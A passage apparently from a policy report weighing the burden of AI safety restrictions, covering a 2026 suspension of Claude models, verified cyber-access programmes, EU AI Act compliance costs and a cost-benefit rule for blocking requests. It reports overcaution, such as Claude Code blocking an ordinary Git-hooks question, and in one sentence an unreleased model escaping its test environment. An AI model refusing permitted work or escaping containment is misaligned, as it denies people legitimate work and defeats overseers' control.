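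Some of those tasks may only be delayed. If the team finishes 40 of them in July, the lasting loss is 17. The equation also needs a separate term for the July catch-up. Otherwise, the extra work will raise the estimate of a normal day's output and overstate the loss.

The measured burden also depends on the outcome chosen. Usage of the withdrawn model falls to zero by definition, so it doesn't measure harm to users. Spending can be misleading because a team that moves to a model at half the price spends less even if its work suffers. Output is a closer measure of the burden, but it misses the extra hours people work to keep output steady.

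Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable in its first three days and a comparison group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. She measured output as the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that were merged within seven days. She could see which Claude model the developers used because Claude's coding tool can add the model's name to each pull request.

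| Period | Share of Fable users' Claude-labelled pull requests that named Fable |
|---|---|
| First three days | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| July 2 to 15 | 26.9% |

Access to Fable raised the merge rate by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. These developers each opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, or 95 over 19 days. If the estimate applies to all 95 pull requests, each developer had about 1.3 fewer changes merged on time, or about four fewer at the upper end of the interval.

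The merge rate is good evidence that the suspension did not stop ordinary programmers from working, but weaker evidence that they lost nothing, because it had little room to improve. Before Fable's release, the same developers had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developers who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. If a developer spent an extra hour correcting Opus's code and then merged it, the merge rate would not show the lost time.

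Hua also found no increase in merge rates after five upgrades to newer Claude models. Either the better models didn't help much, or the merge rate is too crude a measure to show that they did. The July comparison is also weak because Fable came back with tighter limits and developers used it for only about a quarter of their labelled work.

The study covers programmers with public projects, so it can't show what Mythos users lost. Those users were a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for securing important software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The June order did not cover that model, so partners could presumably return to it. One could estimate their loss by comparing how many flaws they found per week with each model, weighted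 by severity.

### What verified access requires

Both companies now offer verified users capabilities they withhold from the public. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
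| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids or payment networks | None |

An individual needs a paid plan, a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, which may be used for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Even the lowest tier requires organisations to use multi-factor authentication and to replace API keys (the passwords that let software call the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the rules get stricter and no longer allow long-lived keys.

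The Red Team tier also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government review Specialized applications together.

The targets have changed during the year. An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, set a target of two business days, and an October version of the current guide raised it to seven. The target also excludes any wait after approval, which is about five business days for customers who get Mythos through another company's cloud.

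Biologists had to wait longer for access to Mythos. By August, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, a separate access programme that R&D World described as invitation-only and for selected US organisations. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Claude Opus 5.5, the older model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A biologist would therefore lose little on this task by using Opus without safeguards. But an unverified biologist has to use Opus with its safeguards on, and Anthropic's comparison does not include a score for that setting.

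OpenAI calls its programme Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak Access. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen security more widely. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants undergo a government ID check. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, such as a small USB device, or they revert to standard access. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that the passkey requirement prevents full automation, which is a burden for a team that wants a model to examine alerts overnight.

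Neither company seems to have published an approval rate or applicants' actual waiting times, but Anthropic said in its earlier guide that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake.

### What approval does not fix

Approved users give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps their data, as it does for Fable users, unless their organisation already has an exemption. Zero data retention is off for requests from the coding tool Cursor to Anthropic's cyber-verified models, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*. A security firm whose clients forbid it to store their code elsewhere may therefore have to give up either the programme or those clients. OpenAI has also warned that it may impose limits where it can't see how customers use its more permissive models, including under zero-retention agreements, according to Botcrawl.

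Anthropic still bans some work in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data, and it keeps its biology safeguards in place for security staff. It also warns that classifiers may block permitted work by mistake.

Approval is also limited to independent bug hunting and security work on an organisation's own systems. A consultancy that wants to use Claude on a client's network needs a second approval for each service, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

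### How a high approval rate can hide exclusion

An approval rate covers only people who applied. To find out how many eligible users a programme reaches, an analyst has to follow them through a funnel:

share with access = share aware × share of those who apply × share approved × share still active

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
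| Eligible | 10,000 | |
| Aware of the programme | 6,000 | 60% |
| Applied | 2,400 | 40% |
| Approved | 2,160 | 90% |
| Still active | 1,620 | 75% |

The company could advertise a 90% approval rate even though only 16.2% of eligible users get access. It rejected just 240 of the 8,380 without access. Approving every applicant would raise the share with access to 18%, while telling every eligible person about the programme would raise it to 27% if the rates at later stages stayed the same.

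A stricter application procedure can raise the approval rate by deterring applicants. Suppose a company would approve 2,160 of 2,400 applicants, or 90%, but a new document requirement deters 800 of them, including 160 the company would have refused. The company now approves 1,520 of the remaining 1,600, or 95%, but 640 fewer people get access.

On Anthropic's business plans, the last stage comes after approval, when an administrator usually has to switch on access and assign it to the right people. If an organisation in one of the higher tiers exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces there lose access until it removes some users. Members can also lose access when security requirements change, as OpenAI's did in September.

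Companies already hold the data for the last three stages and could publish it by country and size of organisation. Measuring awareness would require a survey, ideally one that includes people who have stopped using the service. The count of eligible users at the top of the funnel also needs care, because a company can shrink it by declaring more people ineligible. If the 10,000 eligible users above were part of a group of 12,000 legitimate users, the programme would reach only 13.5% of the people who need it.

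### Country, documents and size

Anthropic's October guide lists the reasons it might turn an organisation down. One is the country where it operates, including the risk that somebody could divert the technology or that the authorities could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These may be sensible tests of risk, but a hospital's security team can do little to change its country's laws.

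Approved foreign customers can still lose access. *Sovereign by necessity* points out that a government can order a hosted model withdrawn at any time, usually leaving the customer with no contractual remedy. A foreign firm therefore has reason to pay for a backup even while access works, and that spending is part of the burden.

Identity checks exclude people who lack the required documents or won't share them. These checks may spread beyond specialists. Techzine reported in June that Anthropic's revised privacy policy allowed it to ask consumers for an ID scan and a photo or video, and to store a map of their facial features. Business customers were exempt. According to TNW's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the company expects to check only a small fraction of its tens of millions of monthly users. Checking even 0.5% of 20 million users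 would affect 100,000 people. To measure exclusion, Anthropic would have to record how many people abandoned the check, how many failed it, and how many of those who failed had a genuine document that the system could not read.

Small organisations have the most trouble with the Red Team tier. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates and supply evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who works alone and keeps client reports confidential may not qualify by either route. Independent researchers can't apply for this tier.

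The paperwork also takes more time per person on a small team. If an application takes 30 hours, that is 24 minutes per person on a team of 75 and 15 hours per person on a team of two.

### Defenders' testimony and the companies' case

Security professionals have complained loudly about these limits. Their accounts are testimony, useful for finding out what goes wrong but not how often.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to reverse the June restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, argued that the order set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. That could deter companies from building defensive tools long after the models returned, an effect that a study of only the 19 days of restrictions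 would miss.

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the burden on defenders when a model's safeguards block their work. Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, advises security teams to track how often models refuse them and to plan accordingly. OffSeq's summary of the article, also titled *The safety penalty*, mentions a 2026 incident in which a cloud model refused requests for forensic help after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies respond to the problem.

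In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), an engineer, complains of being blocked during a much more ordinary task. In April, he asked Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when developers save or share code. Claude Code returned an error that cited prohibited cyber content and pointed him to the verification form. Blocked users can learn about the programme from such a message, but someone with a single question about settings may not think an identity check is worth the trouble.

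Anthropic justifies vetting by arguing that the greatest danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) proposes giving many defenders the model's results without direct access. A security product can run Mythos in the background and show the customer only a list of suggested patches. Anthropic offers this to business customers through its own scanning tool and has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI also presents its programme as a way to give trusted users stronger capabilities.

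Vetting provides the separate check on authorization that Campbell called for. Providing patches without access to the model also removes much of the burden on a hospital that only wants its software fixed. But patches do little for a tester who has to prove that an attack works, or for a researcher whose next question depends on the model's last answer.

### Do refused users switch to open-weight models?

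Users who can't get a restricted model may switch to an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The best-known evidence that users switched in June is weak. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from a reported zero to 6.7%.

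The timing of GLM's jump in traffic fits a product launch better than a reaction to the ban. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order. In the three days between the order and the announcement, traffic to the previous GLM model was below its usual level, even on the Monday. The weekly figures also exaggerate the jump by showing it starting from zero, since the post's daily numbers imply that GLM had almost 2% of traffic in early June.

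Starting the comparison in the week of Fable's release also makes Anthropic's loss look larger. The week before the release, Anthropic handled 4.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, or 19.1% of about 24 trillion. In the last week of June, without Fable, it handled 5.6 trillion, or 17.6% of 32 trillion.

Price is another explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that output from Fable cost $50 per million tokens, compared with $3.48 for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) found that Chinese open-source models had been growing quickly since March, partly because developers were moving easier tasks to cheaper models.

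In Hua's data, 74.6% of the Claude-labelled pull requests from displaced Fable users during the suspension named Opus 4.8. This suggests that most of these users stayed with Anthropic, but the sample leaves out work done with other companies' models, so it can't rule out switching. OpenRouter could test for switching directly by checking whether accounts that used Fable between June 9 and 12 moved more of their traffic to open-weight models than similar accounts that used only Opus.

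If users do switch, the burden and the protection both shrink:

burden = value of the restricted model − value of the substitute

protection = harm possible with the restricted model − harm possible with the substitute

Suppose a legitimate user gets $100 of value a week from the restricted model and $80 from an open-weight one. The restriction costs her $20 a week, plus the trouble of switching. If an attacker could do $1 million of damage with the restricted model and $900,000 with the open-weight one, the restriction prevents only $100,000 of damage.

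The substitute may be much better at one kind of work than another, so the two gaps can differ widely. According to Fortune, DeepSeek has estimated that it is three to six months behind the leading models. That lag might matter little for routine code but a great deal for a difficult attack. In the June case, the gap for attackers may have been small. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in the report behind the order. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's single exploit. However, Anthropic wanted the order lifted, and its tests covered only the behaviour in that report.

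Attackers who switch also leave a service that might have caught them. If the provider's monitoring would have prevented 20% of the damage in the example, the expected damage without the restriction would be $800,000. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers faces no such monitoring, so the restriction would raise the expected damage by $100,000, to $900,000.

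## Compliance costs for small AI developers

Applying for verified access takes far more time per person at a two-person firm than at a large one, and AI laws burden small firms in the same way. Most cost figures concern the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Those duties do not apply yet, so nearly all the figures are forecasts.

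### Why fixed costs weigh on small firms

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. If a law requires every developer to spend €200,000 a year on record-keeping and audits, that expense is 4% of revenue for a firm with €5 million in revenue and 0.02% for a firm with €1 billion. If both firms would otherwise make a profit of 10% of revenue, the expense takes up 40% of the small firm's profit and 0.2% of the large firm's.

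With *m* for the profit margin before compliance, *R* for revenue and *F* for the fixed cost,

profit after compliance = *mR* − *F*

A firm therefore breaks even at a revenue of *F*/*m*, which is €2 million in this example. Most start-ups begin below that level, so they would have to persuade investors to pay for compliance before they had many customers. A large firm can also spread the cost over several products, paying €10,000 for each if it has 20.

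### What one high-risk system would cost

The European Commission ordered a cost study before it published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) carried it out for the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. Their report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, uses a German version of the Standard Cost Model and takes as its typical case a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

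| Yearly cost of meeting the requirements | Per system |
|---|---|
| 343 hours of work at €32 an hour | €10,977 |
| Extra staff | €12,800 |
| Security testing | €5,000 |
| Extra data | €500 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Compliance costs total 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected the total to fall to €18,629 by 2025, because firms would do some of this work anyway and get faster with practice. Certification by an outside body would add €16,800 to €23,000.

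The largest expense is a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. One expert on medical software at Philips estimated that a firm with 100 employees would spend €193,000 to €330,050 to build a system from scratch and take one product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the researchers' workshop thought his estimates were the most realistic.

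Some of the study's choices make the costs look too low. Most experts at the workshop said the study's rate of €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn, and doubling it would add about €11,000 per system. The researchers also left out fees for outside lawyers and the income a firm loses while it waits for certification.

### How the same study led to €31 billion

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation published a much larger estimate in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller started from the Commission's research and put the cost in 2025 alone at €10.9 billion. The Center is part of ITIF, the think tank that also opposes broad chip controls.

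CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. He had also counted work that firms would do without the law. The main step can be written as

total cost = AI investment × 17.22% × high-risk share × share of the work that is new

In the study's high-growth forecast, EU investment in AI totals €182 billion from 2021 to 2025. The table applies different assumptions to that sum.

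| High-risk share | Work counted | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | New work only | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | All | €11.0 billion |
| 10% | All | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | New work only | €2.4 billion |

The top row matches Mueller's total, although his 2025 figure is slightly below the study's €11.4 billion. The high-risk share changes the result tenfold and accounts for nearly all of the gap between €31.3 billion and €2.4 billion. Leaving out work that firms would do anyway reduces the result by only about a quarter.

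Mueller defended his estimate by telling Tech Monitor that up to 35% of the European economy was in sectors the Act covers. CEPS pointed out that the Act regulates only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not every program a school uses. Even if 35% were right, it would support €11 billion rather than €31 billion. The 10% is also an assumption. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, and CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably dispute the number.

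The deduction for work that firms already do is also a guess. Renda and colleagues assumed it could cut the IT industry's costs by at most half, and other industries' costs by less, depending on how much data they use. Mueller objected that if firms already do the work, the law is unnecessary. The Commission answered that safety and basic rights can't depend on companies' goodwill. Both points have some merit, because a law may change only careless firms' behaviour. But an analyst who excludes careful firms' existing work from the law's costs must also exclude the safety it produces from the law's benefits.

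Another assumption makes all five totals too low. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, but they multiply it by each year's new investment, so each system's cost is counted only once. If every system stayed in use and incurred the full cost each year, the top row would rise to €72 billion and the 10% row that counts all work to €7.2 billion. The true totals are probably between the table's figures and these, since staff have to learn the rules only once but must keep monitoring the system. The table also omits certification, which raises the study's own total for high-risk systems from €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion.

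### The small firm with a €400,000 bill

Mueller's other well-known figure is that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. This appears to be the study's highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance (€330,050 + €71,400). The set-up cost is paid only once, so the firm would pay €71,400 in the second year, or 7% of the same profits, and an average of about €137,000 a year over five years.

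A Commission official told Tech Monitor that such a bill would be "truly exceptional" because most of these companies already had quality management systems and would face no additional costs. The Commission's own study contradicts the claim about additional costs, estimating that a 100-person firm with an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and get a product assessed. Renda and colleagues also thought small firms were less likely to have a system already.

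To estimate costs for firms with fewer than 100 employees, they treated half of most set-up costs as fixed and the rest as proportional to staff:

cost = fixed part + variable part × employees/100

The published estimate of the first-year cost for a 50-person firm without a system is €216,000 to €319,000, but the same source's list of fixed and variable costs gives €185,000 to €287,000. The difference is about half the salary of the person who runs the system. The list classes that salary as variable, while the published totals seem to treat it as fixed.

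Whether the salary is treated as fixed or variable matters more for smaller firms. At the low end of the estimates, a 100-person firm pays about €2,600 per employee. A ten-person firm pays about €12,000 per employee if the salary is variable and €18,000 if it is fixed. In practice, a firm that small would probably give the compliance work to an employee who already has another job.

Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid high-risk products. Renda and colleagues recognise that this would lower the total compliance cost while leaving customers with fewer products. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the study more broadly, describing a compliance total as a useful first step that leaves out uneven effects on small firms, higher prices for consumers and the cost of uncertainty.

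### Later deadlines and the savings forecast

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a week before the deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028, according to the law firm White & Case's guide *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

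When the European Commission proposed this package in November 2025, it forecast savings of €297 million to €433 million a year. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives the calculation.

| Proposed change | Forecast saving per year |
|---|---|
| No duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| High-risk duties wait for technical standards | €68–204 million |
| Central supervision of some systems | €3.7 million |
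| Simpler documents for mid-sized firms | €2.5 million |
| Fewer systems to register | €0.15 million |

The largest saving comes from assuming that the training duty costs each of about 223,000 companies €1,000 a year. But the final law softened the duty and still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. If those measures cost half as much as the original duty, the saving falls by €111 million.

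The Commission's estimate of the saving from waiting for standards depends on a very small survey. The Commission asked companies that had signed its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early preparation, how much more compliance would cost without standards. The published percentages are consistent with only 15 or 30 respondents, and 40% gave no figure. Counting those non-answers as zero reproduces the Commission's average increase of 34%. Excluding them raises the average to 57% and the estimated saving to between €113 million and €340 million. But the saving would last only until the standards were ready, so the Commission should not have counted it as recurring every year.

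The estimate for mid-sized firms seems to contain a mistake. The Commission started with 38,000 such companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that 10% of the developers make high-risk systems. This gives about 520 companies, not the 1,250 in the document. Leaving out the 41% gives almost 1,270, so the Commission probably forgot that step. With 520 companies, the total saving would be about €1 million. The saving per company, €2,000, is a quarter of the documentation and information costs in the 2021 study, so the newer forecast depends on the older one.

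### What firms expect to pay

Nobody can yet observe what the high-risk duties cost, but some companies have estimated what other parts of the Act cost them. In the AI Pact survey, 36% of respondents put the additional yearly cost of the original staff-training duty at no more than €10,000, and 8% put it above €100,000. Almost half of the companies surveyed had more than 750 employees, so the results are a poor guide to small firms' costs.

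*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that still uses Mueller's total in its headline, cites a broader estimate of compliance costs. The estimate, from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, is €300,000 a year, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. That is close to the first-year cost in the 2021 study but about four times its cost for later years. If much of the certification expense occurs only once, €300,000 is too high for a typical year.

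Uncertainty about the Act is itself a burden. A founder who spends a month working out whether her product is high-risk has lost that month even if it isn't. In a 2025 consultation that the Commission's document summarises, 52 AI developers named doubts about the Act's scope and rules as a major obstacle. That number doesn't show how common the problem is, because people with complaints are more likely to answer consultations.

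### Size thresholds as relief

The EU reduces the burden on small firms mainly by giving them easier versions of the same duties rather than exempting them. Small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees, can use simpler technical documents and quality systems in proportion to their size. They also get priority access to sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision. The 2026 law extends several of these benefits to "small mid-caps". WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* gives the limits for this group as 750 employees and a turnover of €150 million.

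Small firms also face lower maximum fines. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm the limit is whichever is lower, so a company with €5 million in revenue risks at most €150,000. White & Case warn that the easier route leaves many of the requirements in place. The trade group ACT, which had called the duties disproportionate for small companies, says in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026) that the new law addresses several of its members' concerns but leaves gaps.

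California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, exempts almost all AI developers because it covers only those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training costs about $140 million. Covered developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks.

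New York's legislature first wrote its RAISE Act to cover companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to use California's revenue threshold instead. A revenue threshold protects young firms, but unlike a threshold based on training costs, it can also exempt a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold very little.

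Any threshold can discourage growth, because a firm that crosses it takes on all the extra duties at once. The EU gave this as a reason for extending relief to small mid-caps. The extension makes the increase in duties at 250 employees smaller but creates another increase at 750.

### How firms just below a threshold reveal its cost

When a rule applies only above a certain size, some firms stay just below it, and economists can use this "bunching" to estimate what the rule costs. Suppose there would be 100 firms at every headcount from 45 to 60 without a rule. If a law applies to firms with 50 or more employees, there might instead be 600 firms with 49 employees and none with 50 to 54. The extra 500 firms at 49 would have grown to between 50 and 54 employees without the law.

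A firm that would otherwise have 54 employees gives up €25,000 a year in profit by stopping at 49 to avoid the law, so avoiding it must be worth at least that much to the firm. A firm that would otherwise have 55 employees would give up €30,000, and it complies instead. The law therefore costs firms of this size between €25,000 and €30,000 a year. This estimate requires no survey, and it includes paperwork, management time and anything else the owners dislike about the law.

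Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that, in data from 1995 to 2007, the number of firms drops sharply after 49 employees. It estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

Their estimates of the loss to the whole economy vary much more, from 0.7% of GDP if wages adjust freely to 3.4% if French wages are slow to fall. Workers lose the most in the model, while small firms gain, partly because they can hire more cheaply. Bunching just below a threshold is therefore better evidence of the cost to firms near it than of the cost to a country. Some firms may also report 49 employees when they have more, which would exaggerate the effect on hiring.

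The method will be hard to use on AI laws. If the EU has about 520 high-risk developers among its small mid-caps, there is roughly one firm for each headcount between 250 and 750, which is too few to produce a visible cluster. Even fewer companies are near California's $500 million threshold. A European firm can also escape the high-risk duties by dropping a product instead of limiting its size, which would leave no cluster.

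### Compliance work at firms of different sizes

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures compliance costs by estimating how much of each occupation's work consists of following government rules. It bases these estimates on descriptions of the occupation's tasks and combines them with data on occupations and wages at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014. For example, if a firm pays an accountant €60,000 and a quarter of her tasks concern regulation, €15,000 of her salary counts as a compliance cost.

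Compliance took up about 1.3% of the average firm's wage bill. This share rose with firm size, peaked at around 500 employees and then declined, whereas it would have fallen steadily if all compliance costs were fixed. Small firms may spend a smaller share because many rules exempt them, while very large firms benefit from economies of scale. Medium-sized firms may therefore need relief most, which supports the EU's decision to extend it to small mid-caps.

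A low share of wages spent on compliance does not prove that small firms have a light burden. A ten-person company often hires an outside lawyer, whose fee does not appear in its wage bill. It may also fail to follow rules it doesn't know about, as many small firms do with the GDPR. The data also leave out firms that closed because of compliance costs. The figures cover the whole US economy before modern AI laws existed, so they can't show how the AI Act will affect developers.

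### When exempt firms still pay

A small firm can be exempt from a law and still have to help its customers comply. Suppose a five-person company sells text-recognition software to three banks, which build it into systems for deciding on loans. The banks are responsible for the high-risk systems, but the AI Act requires a written agreement under which the supplier gives them the information they need. If each bank sends its own questionnaire, and each questionnaire takes 60 hours to answer, the supplier spends 180 hours. At €50 an hour, that costs €9,000, compared with €3,000 if all three banks accepted the same answers.

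Renda and colleagues describe a similar problem with certification. A developer can certify a system once for up to €23,000, but ten buyers who each certify the same unchanged system could pay €230,000 between them. The researchers assumed that developers, business users and final customers would eventually share compliance costs equally. That seems optimistic for a five-person supplier that depends on one large bank, because the bank can insist on extra documents without paying more for the product.

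Costs passed on by contract can also distort a comparison between covered and exempt firms. If a law costs each covered firm €10,000 and each exempt supplier €4,000, the comparison shows a burden of only €6,000. Researchers could correct for this if they knew which exempt firms sold to covered ones, but such contracts are usually confidential.

### Whether rules help small firms win customers

Clear rules can also benefit a small developer. A hospital may trust a famous supplier's reputation but have no easy way to judge a start-up, and a recognised certificate would give the start-up something to show. If certification costs €23,000 and each extra contract brings in €5,000 of profit, five extra contracts would cover the cost.

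The Commission argued against Mueller that legal certainty and public trust would encourage firms to invest in AI. Mueller replied that there was no evidence of a "trust gap" holding back European start-ups.

Some responses to the 2025 consultation support the Commission's side. Many associations of small businesses asked the Commission not to weaken rules that had let them compete on equal terms. For the high-risk duties, many small firms preferred guidance, simpler compliance and subsidised assessments to changes in the law. Consumer groups and some standards bodies opposed postponing the duties, arguing that it would send a bad signal to companies about to invest in compliance. A start-up that paid for certification early to stand out in 2026 must now wait until December 2027 before the law requires its rivals to meet the same standard.

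These are opinions, and small firms that have already complied have an interest in keeping the rules. Better evidence could come from public tenders, which record who bid and who won. If certificates help newcomers, small firms should win a larger share of contracts for high-risk systems once the duties begin, compared with contracts for other software. Researchers would also have to count the bidders, because the winning share could also rise if the weakest small firms stopped applying.

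## Weighing the burden against the risk removed

Whether a safety measure is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents as well as the burden it imposes. An estimate that a rule costs a small developer €29,000 a year, or that a classifier takes up an afternoon of a biologist's time, covers only the burden. Comparing the two usually means expressing both in money, including the value of preventing a disaster that has never happened.

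### Blocking a single request

Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *L* the harm that blocking it would avert, and *C* the cost of blocking it if it is innocent. On average, a block averts *pL* of harm and imposes a burden of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the company should block when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

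If a wrong block costs $20 and a fraud that the model could assist would cost its victim $1,980, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 20/(20 + 1,980), or 1%. Blocking can therefore make sense even when most blocked users are innocent. In the earlier self-assessment example, only 78 of 10,077 flags were right. At $20 per wrong block, blocking all the flagged conversations would be worthwhile if each harmful one did more than about $2,560 of damage.

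*L* covers only the harm that the block prevents. If a fraudster could find the same advice with a web search, *L* is close to zero, however much the fraud costs.

When *L* is catastrophic, the threshold for blocking is tiny. If a request could lead to a loss of $1 trillion, the company should block it when the chance of that loss is more than 1 in 50 billion. This is a serious reason to block many innocent questions about dangerous germs. But nobody can prove that the chance is below 1 in 50 billion even for a question about baking bread, so the argument needs limits on both *L* and *p*.

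If *L* has no upper bound, the threshold falls to zero and the company should block everything. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected size of the harm, which it assumes is finite. Anyone using the method still has to specify the loss.

The total number of sessions limits how large *p*, the chance that a session causes a catastrophe, can plausibly be. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion sessions a year. If the company sets *p* at one in a million, it is predicting 1,200 catastrophes a year. If it instead believes that the yearly chance of one trillion-dollar catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, or about 83 cents per session.

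A classifier can then separate the risky sessions from the rest. If it flags 5% of sessions and these carry 90% of the risk, the expected loss is $15 for each flagged session and about 9 cents for each of the others. If a fallback removes the danger and costs an innocent user 20 cents, the company should use it only for flagged sessions. A fallback that costs the user $20 isn't worthwhile even for those.

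### Putting a price on a wrong block

The simplest way to estimate *C* is to multiply the time a user loses by her wage. If an engineer earns $60 an hour, a block that delays her by 12 seconds costs her 20 cents, and one that delays her by an hour costs her $60. But this method assigns almost no burden to someone who gives up immediately, even if the answer would have been very valuable to her. It is also unclear what wage to use for students or retired people, and the method leaves out the damage from a server that nobody patched.

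The price difference between the stronger model and the fallback gives another estimate. If a session costs 40 cents on the stronger model and 20 cents on the fallback, a user who chooses the stronger model must value the improvement at 20 cents or more. She may value it at far more, especially in the sessions that a classifier is likely to flag. If she pays only the lower price after a fallback, her net loss is the value of the improvement minus the 20 cents she saves. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so their choices reveal little about the value of any one session.

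Researchers can also ask people how much they would pay to avoid blocks, or how much they would have to be paid to accept them. A student might pay only $5 a month to avoid blocks because she has little money, but want $50 a month to accept them. Which figure to use depends partly on whether users have a right to service without blocks.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023), a guide for US agencies on comparing the costs and benefits of rules, favors evidence from real choices over answers to hypothetical questions when the studies are equally good. People don't have to live with the consequences of a hypothetical answer, which may bias what they say. The guide recommends reminding them of their budget and of available substitutes, then checking whether they would pay more to avoid a larger harm. If users say they would pay $5 to avoid one block and the same $5 to avoid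 20, their answers probably reflect annoyance more than the value they place on avoiding blocks.

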